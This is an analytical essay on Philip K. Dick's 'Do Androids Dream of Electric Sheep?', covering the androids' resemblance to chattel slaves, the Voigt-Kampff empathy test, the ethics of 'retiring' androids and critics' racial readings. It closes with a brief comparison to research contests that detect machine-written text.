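# Android Slave Labor in Philip K. Dick's "Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?"

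## Androids as property in the novel's world

In Philip K. Dick's 1968 novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, androids are manufactured organic beings that look human. Characters also call them humanoid robots or "andys". Companies build them for labor in the colonies, colonists on Mars receive them as servants, and police departments on Earth pay men to kill any that escape there.

The story takes place over little more than a day, in 1992 in early editions and in 2021 in some later ones. War has covered Earth in radioactive dust and killed most of its animals. Rick Deckard, a bounty hunter for the San Francisco police, earns a salary plus a thousand dollars for each android he "retires", the official word for killing one. Eight androids with the newest brain unit, the Nexus-6, have fled Mars. Deckard's senior colleague killed two before a third shot him, and Deckard takes over the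 other six. He wants the money to buy a live animal because he is ashamed that the sheep on his roof is electric. He first flies to Seattle to check whether the Voigt-Kampff test, an empathy test that reads involuntary facial and eye reactions, still works on the new type. At the Rosen Association, which makes the Nexus-6, he meets Rachael Rosen, who turns out to be an android.

Back in San Francisco, Deckard kills Max Polokov, then goes after Luba Luft, an opera singer whose voice he admires. Another bounty hunter, Phil Resch, kills an android police inspector named Garland and wounds Luft. Deckard then kills her and discovers that he has begun to feel for some of the androids he hunts. He spends the bounty on a goat. He sleeps with Rachael and finds he cannot kill her, but he goes on to kill the last three androids, Pris Stratton and Roy and Irmgard Baty, in a derelict building where a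 lonely man named John Isidore has taken them in. Rachael throws the goat off the roof. Deckard flies into the desert and brings home a toad, a species everyone thought extinct, but his wife finds a control panel in its belly and they learn it is electric.

### The emigration scheme

The androids were developed from a weapon used in the war, the Synthetic Freedom Fighter. Modified to work on alien worlds, it became what the narrator calls the "mobile donkey engine" of colonization (chapter 2), after the small steam engine used for hauling loads. Under U.N. law, every emigrant automatically receives an android of whatever subtype he chooses, and the subtypes have become as numerous as American car models in the 1960s. The narrator describes the android as the carrot and the fallout as the stick in getting people to emigrate.

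The android servant is a public inducement to emigrate, not a luxury for rich colonists. In chapter 4, Deckard reflects that android manufacture and the colonies have grown so dependent on each other that if one collapsed, the other would too. Anyone who proposed freeing the androids would therefore be attacking the main policy for getting people off a poisoned planet.

In chapter 2, Isidore hears a television advertisement for androids. His broken set picks up only the government channel, so the sponsor is Washington. The announcer promises a return to "the halcyon days of the pre-Civil War Southern states", with an android made to order as a body servant or a tireless field hand. Slaveholders used "body servant" for an enslaved person who waited on the master and "field hand" for one who worked the crops. The word "slave" doesn't appear in the advertisement, but Dick uses it in chapter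 9, when Luba Luft rehearses *The Magic Flute* with a chorus of the Moor's slaves.

The announcer then turns to Mrs. Maggie Klugman, a recent arrival in New New York, Mars. She tells him that she and her family noticed the dignity most, meaning their own, and that having a servant she can depend on in troubled times reassures her. She next recalls that on Earth she and her husband nearly worried themselves to death that the authorities would class them as damaged by the dust, and that the worry vanished once they emigrated. The android seems to do more for her than housework, because it gives a permanent inferior to a woman who might have lost her place in respectable humanity at any medical checkup.

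This is sales talk, which Mrs. Klugman delivers in a tired, dry voice. The novel has no scenes on Mars, so the reader learns about android labor there from the advertisement, police files and fugitives who have good reason to hide what they were. Pris Stratton, while pretending to be a human colonist, tells Isidore that Mars is lonely and that the androids are lonely too (chapter 13).

### How far the androids are chattel slaves

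Under chattel slavery, a person is legally another's movable property. In the American South, which the advertisement presents as a model, owners could sell enslaved people or leave them to heirs, and did not pay them for their work. Enslaved people could not legally own anything, and paid catchers hunted those who ran away.

Android ownership in the novel closely resembles slavery. The emigrant takes "possession" of an android (chapter 2), Deckard thinks of the android and emigrant as servant and master (chapter 3), and Rachael calls herself the "legal property" of her maker (chapter 17). The evidence about labor is thinner but also suggests slavery. Roy Baty's police file lists him as a pharmacist on Mars, but Deckard takes that for a cover story and guesses that Baty was a field hand who wanted something better (chapter 16). He supposes that androids kill their employers and flee to live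 "without servitude", and he pictures Luft toiling across a barren field when she could have been singing Mozart. No one mentions wages for this work, whereas the fugitives take jobs on Earth, Luft as a singer and Polokov as a trash collector.

The rule about property comes out in an odd scene in chapter 12. Resch has come to suspect that he is an android with false memories. He keeps a squirrel, which he loves, and he offers to write out a will leaving it to Deckard in case Deckard has to kill him. Deckard replies that androids cannot will anything, because they cannot possess anything to will. Resch tells him to just take it, then. (The test shows that Resch is human, so the squirrel was his all along.)

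The pursuit of escaped androids also resembles American slavery, except that Deckard kills fugitives instead of returning them. Slave catchers normally wanted their captives alive, since a living captive was worth money to the owner. Many escaped androids may have no owner left to return to, because fugitives have killed humans to get away, but no character even suggests sending one back to the colonies. An android's illegal presence on Earth is enough reason to kill it. This is harsher than the American practice, and it makes economic sense in a world where the government gives androids away.

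Other marks are missing or hard to make out:

- No colonist in the novel buys or sells an android, and Dick does not explain whether the recipient may resell one or leave it to his children.
- Slavery in the South passed from mother to child. Androids cannot bear children (chapter 16), so every new one comes from a factory.
- Nobody mentions a way for an owner to set an android free.
- Slavers took people, or their ancestors, out of an earlier freedom. An android has no earlier life to lose, though some carry false memories of one.
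- The law forbids sex with androids, on Earth and in the colonies (chapters 12 and 21), whereas Southern law gave enslaved women almost no protection from their owners. Resch says that colonists keep android mistresses regardless. The ban may exist to guard human morals and not the androids.

The androids' legal status therefore resembles chattel slavery more closely than the history behind that status does. Critics have freely used the word "slavery" for it. *Do Androids Dream of Black Sheep?*, an article in the journal *Foundation*, treats the novel as a "quasi-slave narrative", and *Colonial Mimicry in Philip Dick's Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* counts the androids among the colonized, as objects of slavery.

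### Rachael Rosen, company property

Rachael is the only android whose legal status the novel spells out. Deckard first takes her for the niece of Eldon Rosen, who heads the Rosen Association. When she fails the Voigt-Kampff test, Eldon insists that she is a human who grew up on a spaceship, which would make the test worthless. Deckard then exposes her with one last question. Eldon tells her not to be afraid, because she is the association's property and not an escaped android. She is "used as a sales device for prospective emigrants" (chapter 5). When he puts a comforting hand on her shoulder, she flinches.

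Rachael Rosen survives because the Rosen Association owns her. Deckard immediately agrees not to retire her. When he threatens to kill her in chapter 17, one of the first things she says is that he would be fined, because she belongs to the association and is "not in the same class" as the fugitive androids. The law protects her life as company property. Similarly, under Southern slave law, a man who killed another man's slave could have to pay the owner damages.

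Before she is exposed as an android, Rachael bargains hard for the firm. The Rosens offer Deckard an owl in exchange for his silence about the failed test. Rachael first insists that he may not leave the owl to anyone in his will, then gives way on that point but demands its offspring for the firm. Although she is property herself, she is setting the terms on which a free man may bequeath what he owns.

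Rachael Rosen's duties also go beyond sales. By her own count, she has slept with nine bounty hunters, because the association found that they usually could not go on killing androids afterward (chapter 17). It is impossible to tell whether she could have refused. She calls the association "we" and plainly enjoys her victory over Deckard, but she also says that Luft was a close friend of hers for almost two years, so she may have been working for the fugitives as much as for the association. Eldon's claim in chapter 5 that she did not know she was an android is very hard to reconcile with this, so either he was lying again or Dick lost track of what he had written.

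### Specials, animals and Mercerism

Specials, like androids, are near the bottom of this society. They are humans whom the authorities class as genetically or mentally damaged by fallout and bar from emigrating. Isidore is a special who has also failed a test of minimum mental faculties, so people call him a "chickenhead." A special has "ceased, in effect, to be part of mankind" (chapter 2), and Isidore cannot marry. Deckard admits that Nexus-6 androids are cleverer than several classes of special (chapter 3). When Isidore realizes that his new friends are androids, he immediately sees that they are like him, because he is not allowed to go to Mars and they are not allowed to come to Earth (chapter 14).

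Isidore resembles the androids, but the law treats him differently. He drives a truck for pay, borrows two weeks' salary to buy peaches and cheese, and keeps a bottle of wine in a bank deposit box. People despise him, but no one owns him, and no one may legally shoot him for a bounty.

Electric animals are another kind of property that resembles androids. Live animals are so scarce that a catalogue prices an ostrich at thirty thousand dollars, while an electric one costs under eight hundred (chapter 3). People who cannot afford a live animal keep an electric one and pass it off as real. Looking at the Rosens' owl, Deckard resents having to tend a sheep that does not know he exists. It occurs to him that the android might be a highly evolved electric animal, or the sheep a crude android, and both thoughts repel him (chapter 4). The comparison is also physically inaccurate, since Deckard later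 tells Rachael that she is organic and biologically alive, not made of transistor circuits like a false animal (chapter 17).

Live animals are also property in this world. People buy them on installments, and dealers can repossess them. But animals are sacred too, so ownership alone cannot explain why androids rank so low. The ranking comes from Mercerism, the novel's religion of shared feeling. Believers grip the two handles of an empathy box and merge with everyone else doing the same. Together they experience an old man, Wilbur Mercer, climbing a hill while unseen enemies stone him, and they suffer real wounds. Caring for an animal is a duty of the faith, and specials can take part as fully as anyone, but androids cannot. Garland complains that on Earth people find every worm and wood louse more desirable than all the androids together (chapter 11).

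### Eldon Rosen's defense

Only Eldon Rosen defends the making of androids at any length. In chapter 5, Deckard complains that nobody forced the Rosen Association to develop androids that the police can barely detect. Rosen answers that the firm produced what the colonists wanted, as every business does, and that if it had not built "these progressively more human types," its competitors would have.

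The claim about competitors is believable. Characters mention android models from at least four other makers, and Sudermann's T-14 had already caused the same trouble. More than fifty T-14s reached Earth, and some went undetected for up to a year (chapter 3). The Rosens did not start this competition, but their argument proves only that androids would exist without them. Any slave trader could have made the same argument by pointing to the other traders. It is also weaker coming from the largest manufacturer in the solar system, because its withdrawal from the market would disrupt the whole colonial program.

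What colonists wanted is less clear than Eldon claims. The advertisement offers loyalty and freedom from trouble, and Mrs. Klugman praises reliability. Lonely settlers might well pay for a companion with a human manner, but they don't need an android that can pass a police test, since they already know which member of the household is an android. Yet Rachael says, drunk and perhaps not seriously, that the firm intends to keep modifying its androids until no one can tell them from humans (chapter 16). That would help the company or fugitive androids, but not the customer, whose servant would be better equipped to escape.

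Eldon is responding only to Deckard's complaint that the Nexus-6 endangers people, and neither man asks whether the firm wrongs the androids it makes. Eldon then tells Deckard that the police have very probably killed real humans with weak empathy, and that this makes their position morally bad while his own is not. He says this with Rachael in the room, to support his lie that she is his niece.

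### Whether "slavery" is the right word

One objection to calling the androids slaves is that only persons can be held in chattel slavery. A tractor has an owner, works without pay and can leave nothing in a will, but nobody calls it a slave. If androids have no inner life, the government's advertisement is merely in bad taste, and Deckard is right to tell Rachael that a humanoid robot is like any other machine (chapter 4).

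The objection has support in the novel and in Dick's later writing. Deckard senses the same coldness in one android after another. Isidore, who likes the androids, tells them that they are not actually alive (chapter 14). In a later essay, quoted in Barlow's *Victimized Victimizers* (1991), Dick called the android "a thing somehow generated to deceive us in a cruel way", though Barlow adds that this is only one of Dick's descriptions.

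One reply is that people forbid androids to carry weapons and pay bounty hunters to track them down, which no one would do with a tractor. Such measures make sense only against something with purposes of its own, but a clever enough machine could have purposes and feel nothing. The moments when androids appear to feel are stronger evidence. Luft screams when Resch's beam hits her, and Rachael asks Deckard to kill her in a way that will not hurt. A skeptic can call this imitation, and Luft herself says that her life on Earth has consisted of imitating humans (chapter 12). Roy Baty's cry of anguish when Deckard shoots Baty's wife (chapter 19) is harder to dismiss this way, because Deckard already knows Baty is an android and Baty gains nothing by crying out.

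Okapal (2023), in *Disentangling Human Nature from Moral Status*, distinguishes two senses of the word "human": a metaphysical sense, which names a kind of being, and a moral sense, which credits a being with moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake. Androids are not human in the first sense, since they come from a factory. Whether they have moral status is a separate question, but the law in the novel does not treat it as one. Under that law, anyone who lacks empathy is a thing that people may own or kill. Deckard believes that the manufacturers built this lack into androids on purpose (chapter 16). If he is right, they created the defect that entitles people to own androids.

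## The empathy test and what it is supposed to prove

The police look for this missing empathy with the Voigt-Kampff test. Intelligence tests had stopped catching androids years earlier, and when the T-14 evaded every other method, the Pavlov Institute in the Soviet Union devised an empathy scale that detected it (chapter 3). The only other check Deckard knows at the start is a bone marrow analysis, which is conclusive but slow and painful, and the courts won't let the police force it on a living suspect (chapter 5). In practice, a bounty hunter shoots a suspect who fails the empathy test, and a laboratory analyzes the marrow afterward.

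### How the test works

Deckard sticks a flat mesh disk to the suspect's cheek. It measures how far the capillaries in the face widen, which he calls the "shame" or "blushing" reaction to something morally shocking. He also shines a thin beam of light into one eye to detect small changes in eye-muscle tension. Each instrument moves a needle on a dial. He explains that people can control their breathing and heart rate but not the blushing reaction (chapter 4).

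He then describes a series of social situations and times the suspect's reactions. Most of the situations involve harm to an animal, often in a passing detail. The suspect has to answer aloud, but the answers don't count. Deckard admits that an android's face is physically capable of the same reactions, but the questions don't trigger them.

Rachael Rosen's examination in chapter 5 goes like this:

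| Situation | What Rachael says | What the needles do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone gives her a calfskin wallet | She would report the giver to the police | Swing far into the red |
| Her little boy shows her his butterflies and killing jar | She would take him to the doctor | Move, but less far |
| A wasp crawls on her wrist | She would kill it | Barely tremble |
| A magazine shows a nude woman on a bearskin rug | She asks if the test is for homosexuality | Stay still |
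| Her husband hangs the picture in his study | She wouldn't let him | Move |
| A chef drops a live lobster into boiling water | She calls it depraved | Stay still |
| A stag's head hangs in a rented cabin | She objects to the head | Stay within the green |
| A man jilts her while she is pregnant, and she has an abortion | She never would, and it carries a life sentence | Swing far into the red |
| A date's bedroom has bullfight posters | She asks what a bullfight poster is | Flutter, with no real reading |
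| Banquet guests eat raw oysters | "Ugh" | Swing quickly |
| The main course is boiled dog | Nothing | Move less than for the oysters |

Deckard concludes that Rachael Rosen is an android. When he describes a lobster being boiled alive, she protests but the needles stay still, so he judges the protest simulated. When he describes a magazine picture of a nude woman on a bearskin rug, she thinks about the woman and misses the bear. But the needles also go far into the red twice, and Dick never gives a scoring rule, so readers can't check how Deckard reaches his verdict from these mixed results.

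Eldon Rosen's cover story about the spaceship exploits a real weakness in the test. He claims that Rachael never picked up the normal reactions because she had only nine adults and a tape library to learn from. This is plausible because people have to learn to find a bearskin rug shocking. Galvan (1997), in *Entering the Posthuman Collective*, quotes the critic Judith Kerman's remark that indifference to the test's scenes would not distinguish an android from a modern American. Deckard believes Eldon and thinks his test is finished.

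Then Deckard notices that Rachael keeps calling the owl "it". He sits her down again, strokes his briefcase and tells her that it is "babyhide", made from human babies. The needles swing wildly, but only after a pause that he knows should not be there.

Rachael's reaction is as strong as it should be, but it comes a fraction of a second late, and only that delay gives her away. With the lobster, the reaction Deckard was looking for never came, yet he treats the two results as the same defect. Presumably he thinks she had to work out what a person would feel. But slower nerves would produce the same delay, and so might the effort of taking in a word like "babyhide".

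Deckard's superior, Inspector Bryant, wanted him to test a mix of humans and androids in Seattle without knowing which were which. Instead, Deckard tests only one of the ten subjects, tells the Rosens that he can extrapolate, and flies home. He leaves without learning how often the test wrongly identifies a human as an android, which was half of what Bryant sent him to find out.

### The Boneli test

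In chapter 10 Deckard meets Phil Resch, who has never heard of the Voigt-Kampff test and uses the Boneli Reflex-Arc Test instead. The suspect presses a button when a light flashes or a sound plays, and the examiner times about ten presses. Resch says that a reflex in the upper spine takes several microseconds longer in an android. This couldn't work as he describes it, because one person's reaction times vary by thousands of microseconds from press to press. The test includes no questions about animals, and Resch doesn't mention empathy.

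In *Policing the Boundaries*, Panka calls the Boneli a test of "morphology", or bodily structure, and the Voigt-Kampff a test of behavior. "Behavior" is a slightly odd word, since Deckard ignores what suspects say and reads reactions they can't control. But the contrast matters because a reflex test or marrow sample would be enough to show who was made in a factory, while the Voigt-Kampff also gives the hunter a reason to think that killing the suspect is all right.

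### The argument for killing androids

Deckard works out this reason in chapter 3. He decides that empathy belongs to herd animals, because a predator that felt its prey's wish to live would starve. The android, then, must be a solitary predator. Mercer's rule is "You shall kill only the killers", and Mercerism never makes clear who the killers are, so believers can find them wherever they like. The argument comes to this:

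1. Androids lack empathy.
2. A being that lacks empathy is one of the killers.
3. A follower of Mercer may kill the killers.

A bounty hunter may therefore kill an android. The narrator says Deckard likes to think of androids this way because it makes his job palatable.

Under Deckard's own theory, lacking empathy does not make someone a killer. He thinks that owls, cats and spiders also lack empathy, yet he has wanted an owl all his life, and his religion tells him to cherish animals.

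The test may also mistake some psychiatric patients for androids. In chapter 4, Bryant says that psychiatrists in Leningrad want the police to try it on schizoid and schizophrenic patients with "flattening of affect", or dulled emotional responses. The psychiatrists suspect that a few human beings would fail. If the police tested such people in the field, Bryant says, "You'd be wrong, but by then they'd be dead." Deckard puts the odds of that happening at a million to one, since these patients would be in institutions.

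Neither man suggests that a patient who fails would deserve to die. But if a lack of empathy made someone a killer, shooting that patient would not be a mistake. Bryant calls it a mistake because the patient is human. In this world, people are protected because of their origin, and the police care about empathy only as a sign of it. Sherryl Vint, whom Okapal quotes, compares the line between humans and androids to the one between humans and animals, and says that such a line lets people use violence without ethical consequence. The example of the patients supports Vint's claim, although most animals in this novel are now protected too.

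Resch has a better argument that doesn't depend on empathy. In chapter 12, he says that the androids killed humans to escape and that bounty hunters are acting in defense. That might justify hunting a particular android who had killed someone, but it can't justify shooting a suspect for blushing too late on the test, because a delayed blush isn't evidence of what the suspect has done.

Mercer's rule also permits less than Deckard thinks. It forbids killing anyone except the killers, and Deckard treats that exception as permission. When he meets Mercer through the empathy box in chapter 15, Mercer tells him to carry out his task "even though you know it's wrong".

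### Whether androids lack empathy

The strongest evidence that the androids lack empathy comes in chapter 18. John Isidore finds a live spider and brings it upstairs to show Pris Stratton and the Batys. Pris thinks it has more legs than it needs. Irmgard Baty hands her cuticle scissors, and Pris snips the legs off one by one, smiling, while Isidore pleads with her. When the spider stops moving, Roy Baty holds a match near it until it crawls. Irmgard, seeing Isidore's face, offers to pay him the catalogue price. Pris remarks that he is upset and cuts off another leg. Isidore pushes her away and drowns the spider.

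These androids can read Isidore's feelings. Irmgard says his silence makes her terribly upset. But his distress doesn't stop them, and the spider's pain doesn't seem to affect them at all.

In chapter 11, when Deckard taunts the android police inspector Garland that androids don't cover for each other, Garland snaps back that "we lack a specific talent you humans possess", which he believes is called empathy. He may be sneering, but he doesn't dispute Deckard's point. In chapter 12, Deckard says he knows of only two androids who kept pets, and that animals in androids' care generally die.

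During the spider scene, Irmgard says that without the shared experience of Mercerism, androids have only humans' word that humans feel empathy. Meanwhile, Buster Friendly, a television host who is secretly an android, reveals that Mercer's hill was a film set and Mercer a bit-part actor. Roy Baty concludes that empathy itself is a swindle. That doesn't follow, because Isidore is horrified by the scissors without using an empathy box.

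Galvan, however, points out that some androids seem to care for one another, and even for humans. Rachael speaks of her friendship with Luba Luft. Galvan also quotes N. Katherine Hayles on the death of Deckard's goat, which Rachael may have killed out of jealousy or to avenge her friends. Either motive would mean she was attached to someone. Galvan argues that what passes for empathy among humans owes more to culture than to human nature, and that the government uses Mercerism to keep people isolated and obedient. The test questions support the claim about culture. The claim about the government goes further than the novel does, because the actor who played Mercer never met his employer and nobody finds out who it was.

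Luba Luft attacks the test more directly. In chapter 9, Deckard tells her that one of the signs he looks for is that an android doesn't care what happens to other androids. "Then," she replies, "you must be an android." He kills androids for a living, so he shows the sign himself. She offers to take the test if he will take it first. He refuses, and she spends the rest of the examination asking for the German word for "wasp" and confusing Currier and Ives, the printmakers, with curried rice. Deckard can't tell whether she does this deliberately. Galvan thinks she does, to escape a language in which she is already condemned.

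Resch seems to prove Luft right. He kills readily, Deckard accuses him of enjoying it, and Garland has said that he is an android. Deckard gives him the Voigt-Kampff test in chapter 12, hoping that he will fail, but he passes as human. Deckard then says that Resch has a defect in his empathy that hunters don't test for, in his feelings toward androids. Resch replies that of course they don't test for it, because people couldn't protect themselves if they extended their empathy to androids. The test therefore leaves out empathy toward androids, the one kind that would interfere with its use.

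Deckard next puts the disk on his own cheek and asks Resch to read the dials. He imagines riding down in an elevator with an android he has captured, when someone suddenly kills it. The needles show 2.8 and 3.3, which Resch calls no particular response. Deckard adds that the android is female, and the readings rise to 4.0 and 6. Humans show about the same response to most of the questions, so Deckard decides he can feel empathy for at least some androids.

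Deckard's test of himself is a poor experiment. Resch attributes the result to sexual attraction, and the jump in the reading at the word "female" fits that explanation. But the word also reminds Deckard of Luft, who has just died in an elevator. He needed to ask about a male android he admired to tell the two explanations apart, and he doesn't. He also tells Resch to ignore the time lapse, the measurement that exposed Rachael.

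Panka treats the test as a classification system that keeps breaking down. Polokov shoots a hunter during one examination, Luft talks her way out of another, and Deckard kills the last three androids without testing them. Panka counts only Deckard's self-test as a success. This is too harsh, since Deckard was right about Rachael both times and nothing in the novel overturns the result for Resch. Panka argues more convincingly that Deckard afterward redraws the categories instead of giving them up. When he learns that his toad is electric, he says that electric things have their lives too, but that he would prefer to know.

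### What Dick meant by an android

Four years after the novel, Dick (1972) used the word "android" largely for people in *The Android and The Human*, a speech to a science fiction convention in Vancouver. He said that people become androids when they let themselves become a means to someone else's ends, or are made into one without knowing or agreeing. He said this requires obedience and, above all, predictability, and that an android cannot make exceptions.

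Dick's example was a pigeon that inspected parts on an assembly line, pecking a button to reject the bad ones and getting a grain of corn each time. It kept pecking after the corn ran out. Dick said that he would have cheated by rejecting a good part when he got hungry, but that an android would sooner starve. His example of a real human being was a girl who pulled up behind a Coca-Cola truck, filled her car with stolen cases, and later returned the empties for the deposit.

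By this standard the fugitives in the novel are hardly androids. Dick recommended lying, evading and forging documents to people living under a totalitarian state, and Luft and Garland live roughly this way. Deckard looks more like the obedient instrument, because he keeps killing people on a list after he has begun to doubt the work.

The speech still includes coldness, since it likens the android to the schizoid person, who thinks through life instead of feeling. Three years later, *Man, Android and Machine* (Dick, 1975) put coldness first, describing androids as "fierce cold things" that try to pass as human. Dick said he did not mean a sincere attempt to create a human being in a laboratory. In both works "android" describes a way of behaving, so a person with human parents can be an android and someone made in a factory might not be.

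### Three separate questions

The Voigt-Kampff test conflates three questions: whether a suspect is artificial, whether it feels empathy, and whether it has moral status. A marrow sample can show only whether the suspect is artificial. Deckard reads his gauges for signs of empathy and uses the result to decide whether the suspect is artificial. He then acts as though he had also settled its moral status, which no instrument in the novel measures.

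Within moral status, Okapal also distinguishes between whether a being counts at all and how much weight it should get. The spider scene shows why whether a being counts can't depend on its empathy. By Deckard's theory, the spider feels nothing for anyone, yet the scene is horrible because what happens to the spider matters. An android could be just as indifferent to others and still suffer. Rachael, drunk and afraid that Pris will kill her, says "I'm empathic about myself" (chapter 16).

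### Machine-written text and imitated feeling

Computer scientists have named a contest in telling human writing from AI writing "Voight-Kampff", using the film's spelling. PAN and ELOQUENT, which organize shared research tasks at the European conference CLEF, have run versions of it since 2024. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) lists it alongside tasks on watermarking and plagiarism. Entrants in 2026 had to classify essays, news and fiction, giving each text a probability between 0 and 1.

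One entry, *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), relied on 44 measurements such as paragraph counts and variety of vocabulary. The team dropped clues tied to particular AI systems because, in a related task, those clues had worked well on the training texts but never appeared in texts of a new kind. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026) reports that structural changes let AI writing get past the best detectors, which is the same trouble police in the novel have with every new brain unit.

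These detectors deal only with origin, not with whether a chatbot feels anything. What a chatbot writes is the same kind of evidence that Deckard rejects when Rachael protests about the lobster. A language model learns from human writing, including people's accounts of pain and pity, so it can produce the right words whether or not it feels anything. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch raised this problem in their 2023 essay *What Has Feelings?* The problem doesn't arise when a crab nurses a wound, because the crab hasn't learned to do so from human writing.

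Deckard avoids the problem for a while by ignoring words and watching the face. But Rachael says that the Rosen Association sent her to observe what gives a Nexus-6 away, as part of its plan to make androids undetectable, and that it is also working on the Boneli reflex (chapter 16). Once a manufacturer designs androids to pass, a well-timed blush is no longer good evidence of empathy, though an android built to blush on time might also feel ashamed.

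## Escape, revolt and killing in the novel and in Blade Runner

The androids on Deckard's list all escaped from Mars, and the police believe they killed people to do it. Dick never shows the escape or the killings.

### Why they leave Mars

Pris Stratton gives the longest account of Mars in chapter 13, while she is still posing as a human colonist. She says she came back "because nobody should have to live there". The planet is so old that she could feel its age in the stones. For a while she lived for a new painkiller that Roy Baty supplied. Then a stamp dealer got her interested in stories about space travel written before it existed. Smugglers steal the old magazines from libraries on Earth and send them to Mars by rocket, where they sell for a fortune because they describe the Mars people had hoped for, with canals and great cities.

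Much of this is hard to believe of a servant. Pris never mentions an owner or any work, and a field hand would probably have had little time for stamps. But the dislike of Mars seems to be real. In chapter 14, Baty tells Isidore, "You wouldn't enjoy Mars," after Isidore has realized that his guests are androids and Baty no longer needs the cover story.

A human colonist might hate Mars as much as the androids did, but Baty's file, which Deckard reads in chapter 16, is evidence that they were also escaping servitude. According to the file, Baty proposed the escape and justified it with a doctrine about "the sacredness of so-called android 'life'". He had also stolen drugs and experimented with them, hoping to give androids a shared experience like that of Mercerism. When that failed, he organized the killings and the flight to Earth.

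After reading the file, Deckard asks himself whether androids dream, the question in the novel's title. By dreams he means ambitions, and he decides that androids evidently have them, since they run away in search of a life without servitude. This is only his guess. No android in the novel complains of having had an owner, though Inspector Garland comes close when he calls the escape "breaking free" (chapter 11).

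The androids say even less about the killings. Pris says that Isidore doesn't understand what they did to get off Mars, and Baty adds, "What we couldn't help doing" (chapter 14). He may mean that their owners left them no other way out, or that it is in androids' nature. Nobody says how many people died or whether any of them had mistreated an android.

### Flight, self-defense and revolt

A slave can run away without hurting anyone, and one who kills a pursuer can claim self-defense. Slaves who revolt also want to overthrow their masters or free other slaves.

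On Earth, the androids mostly hide. None of them suggests going back for the androids still on Mars. When only three are left, they vote on what to do about Isidore, who knows what they are. Baty wants to kill him and hide somewhere else, but his wife and Pris outvote him (chapter 15). Baty has already rigged an alarm that will fill any human intruder with panic, and he doesn't mind that it will affect Isidore too.

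No android kills a human on Earth in any scene of the novel, and most of the violence there starts with a bounty hunter. Polokov shoots Dave Holden during an empathy test. Knowing that Deckard is now hunting him, Polokov disguises himself as a Soviet policeman and ambushes him. Luba Luft holds Deckard at gunpoint but phones the police instead of firing. But the police she reaches are androids, and Irmgard Baty says that Luft expected one of them, Garland, to kill Deckard (chapter 14). Garland points a laser at Deckard, then locks it in a drawer. He later draws another on Phil Resch, who shoots him first.

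Two android operations look more like revolt. One is Garland's police station on Mission Street, a complete imitation of the real one, with its own patrolmen and phone lines that never reach the outside. Garland calls it a "closed loop" (chapter 11). The station protects androids, but it also employs Resch, who kills them, and the androids who run it seem to have no plans beyond staying hidden.

The other is Buster Friendly's television show. Its android host broadcasts to Earth and the colonies twenty-three hours a day, and he uses his great exposé to discredit Mercerism, the religion that sets androids apart. The exposé is a political act of a kind, but he never mentions android labor in the part the reader hears, though a rebel with his audience might be expected to. The clearest sign of revolt in the novel is Baty's doctrine about android life, which the reader learns of only from a sarcastic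 police file. Dick mainly shows androids fleeing, and he leaves the killings that begin their flight unexplained.

### "Retirement" and the death of Luba Luft

In chapter 1, Deckard reflects that Holden would have to "die or retire" before Deckard got the best assignments. For Holden, retiring would mean leaving his job, but bounty hunters also use "retire" to mean killing an android.

The word "retire" also has a legal use. Garland orders a marrow test on Polokov's body so that Deckard can't claim he only "retired an android" (chapter 10). The test result determines whether the killing was murder or paid work. Deckard's wife ignores the distinction and calls him a murderer hired by the police (chapter 1). Isidore believes that the government never kills anyone, for any crime (chapter 14). He has never heard of bounty hunters, and Pris tells him that ordinary people aren't supposed to know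 about them.

In chapter 12, Deckard and Resch look for Luft at an exhibition of the Norwegian painter Edvard Munch. They stop at *The Scream*, and Resch says this must be how an android feels. They find Luft looking at *Puberty*, a picture of a young girl sitting on the edge of a bed. After they seize her, she asks Deckard to buy her a reproduction. The shop has it only in a twenty-five-dollar book, which he buys with his own money.

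In the elevator, Luft tells Deckard that an android would never have done that. She says she has spent her time on Earth imitating "a superior life form", and she taunts Resch with being an android too. Resch draws his laser. Deckard tries to take it, objecting that Resch only wants to shoot her because she is needling him. When Deckard can't get it, he says, "Retire it; kill it now." Resch's beam burns a hole in her stomach. She screams, which reminds Deckard of the painting, and he kills her with his own laser. Then he burns the book to ash.

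Deckard's shot may be an act of mercy, since Luft is badly wounded. But he came to the museum to kill her, and Resch points out that she would have had only another half hour anyway. Resch thinks burning the book was a waste. Deckard says he could afford it because he had made three thousand dollars that day.

Resch now claims that bounty hunters are "acting defensively". He cites the killings on Mars and points out that Polokov and Luft both nearly killed Deckard. The second argument is weak, because Deckard had gone after both of them first. The killings on Mars happened before any bounty hunter was involved, and they would justify arresting Luft and finding out what she did. They don't make her death self-defense, because she was a prisoner between two armed men and was threatening neither of them.

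### Joe Street's reading and its rivals

Joe Street makes the fullest case for treating the androids as rebel slaves, in *Do Androids Dream of Black Sheep?*, published in the Science Fiction Foundation's journal (2020). Street argues that the androids are metaphorically Black and "pass" for white, as some light-skinned African Americans did under segregation. In this reading, Baty resembles both Nat Turner, the enslaved preacher who led a revolt in Virginia in 1831, and Malcolm X, the Black nationalist leader who insisted on the right to self-defense, while Deckard is a slave catcher. Street says the word "retire" suits the androids because their lives consist only of work, so the end of work is death.

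Some of Street's evidence comes from Dick's life. Dick wrote the novel near San Francisco in 1966, the year after the Watts uprising in Los Angeles. In a 1964 essay, he said he would take vengeance on the men who had bombed a church in Birmingham, Alabama, and killed four Black girls. Street's *Roads and Racism* (2025) finds that three of Dick's novels from the early 1960s deal with how Bay Area residents responded to Black social mobility. This evidence makes it likely that Dick had race in mind, but the advertisement's praise of the slaveholding South is stronger evidence because it is in the novel.

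Turner resembles Baty in some ways. He had religious visions, and Baty's file mentions "mystical preoccupations". Both led a small band that killed slaveholders. But Turner's men went from farm to farm gathering recruits, while Baty leaves Mars. The comparison with Malcolm X is weaker, since he argued his case in public and Baty wants only to avoid notice. Street also writes that Resch kills Luft, but Deckard, who had bought her a book, fires the fatal shot.

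The comparison with racial passing fits Luft, who is worn out by imitating people she has learned to call superior. But Street notes that passing threatened segregation because it showed that race had no biological meaning, and a marrow test does find a biological difference in androids. The androids' coldness is a bigger problem for the comparison, because racists falsely claimed that Black people felt less than whites, whereas Dick's androids really do cut the legs off a spider. Street treats the novel as an expression of white fears that Deckard eventually sees through. That would explain Deckard's prejudices but not the spider scene, which the reader sees through Isidore, who likes the androids and wants them to stay.

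Sims argues in *The Dangers of Individualism and the Human Relationship to Technology* that the androids chiefly serve to define humanity. Whatever separates people from such a close copy must be what makes them human, and in the novel that is empathy. Sims also thinks colonists want androids more for company than for service. On this reading, some androids kill their owners and flee because their makers gave them almost every human faculty and then shut them out of the human community.

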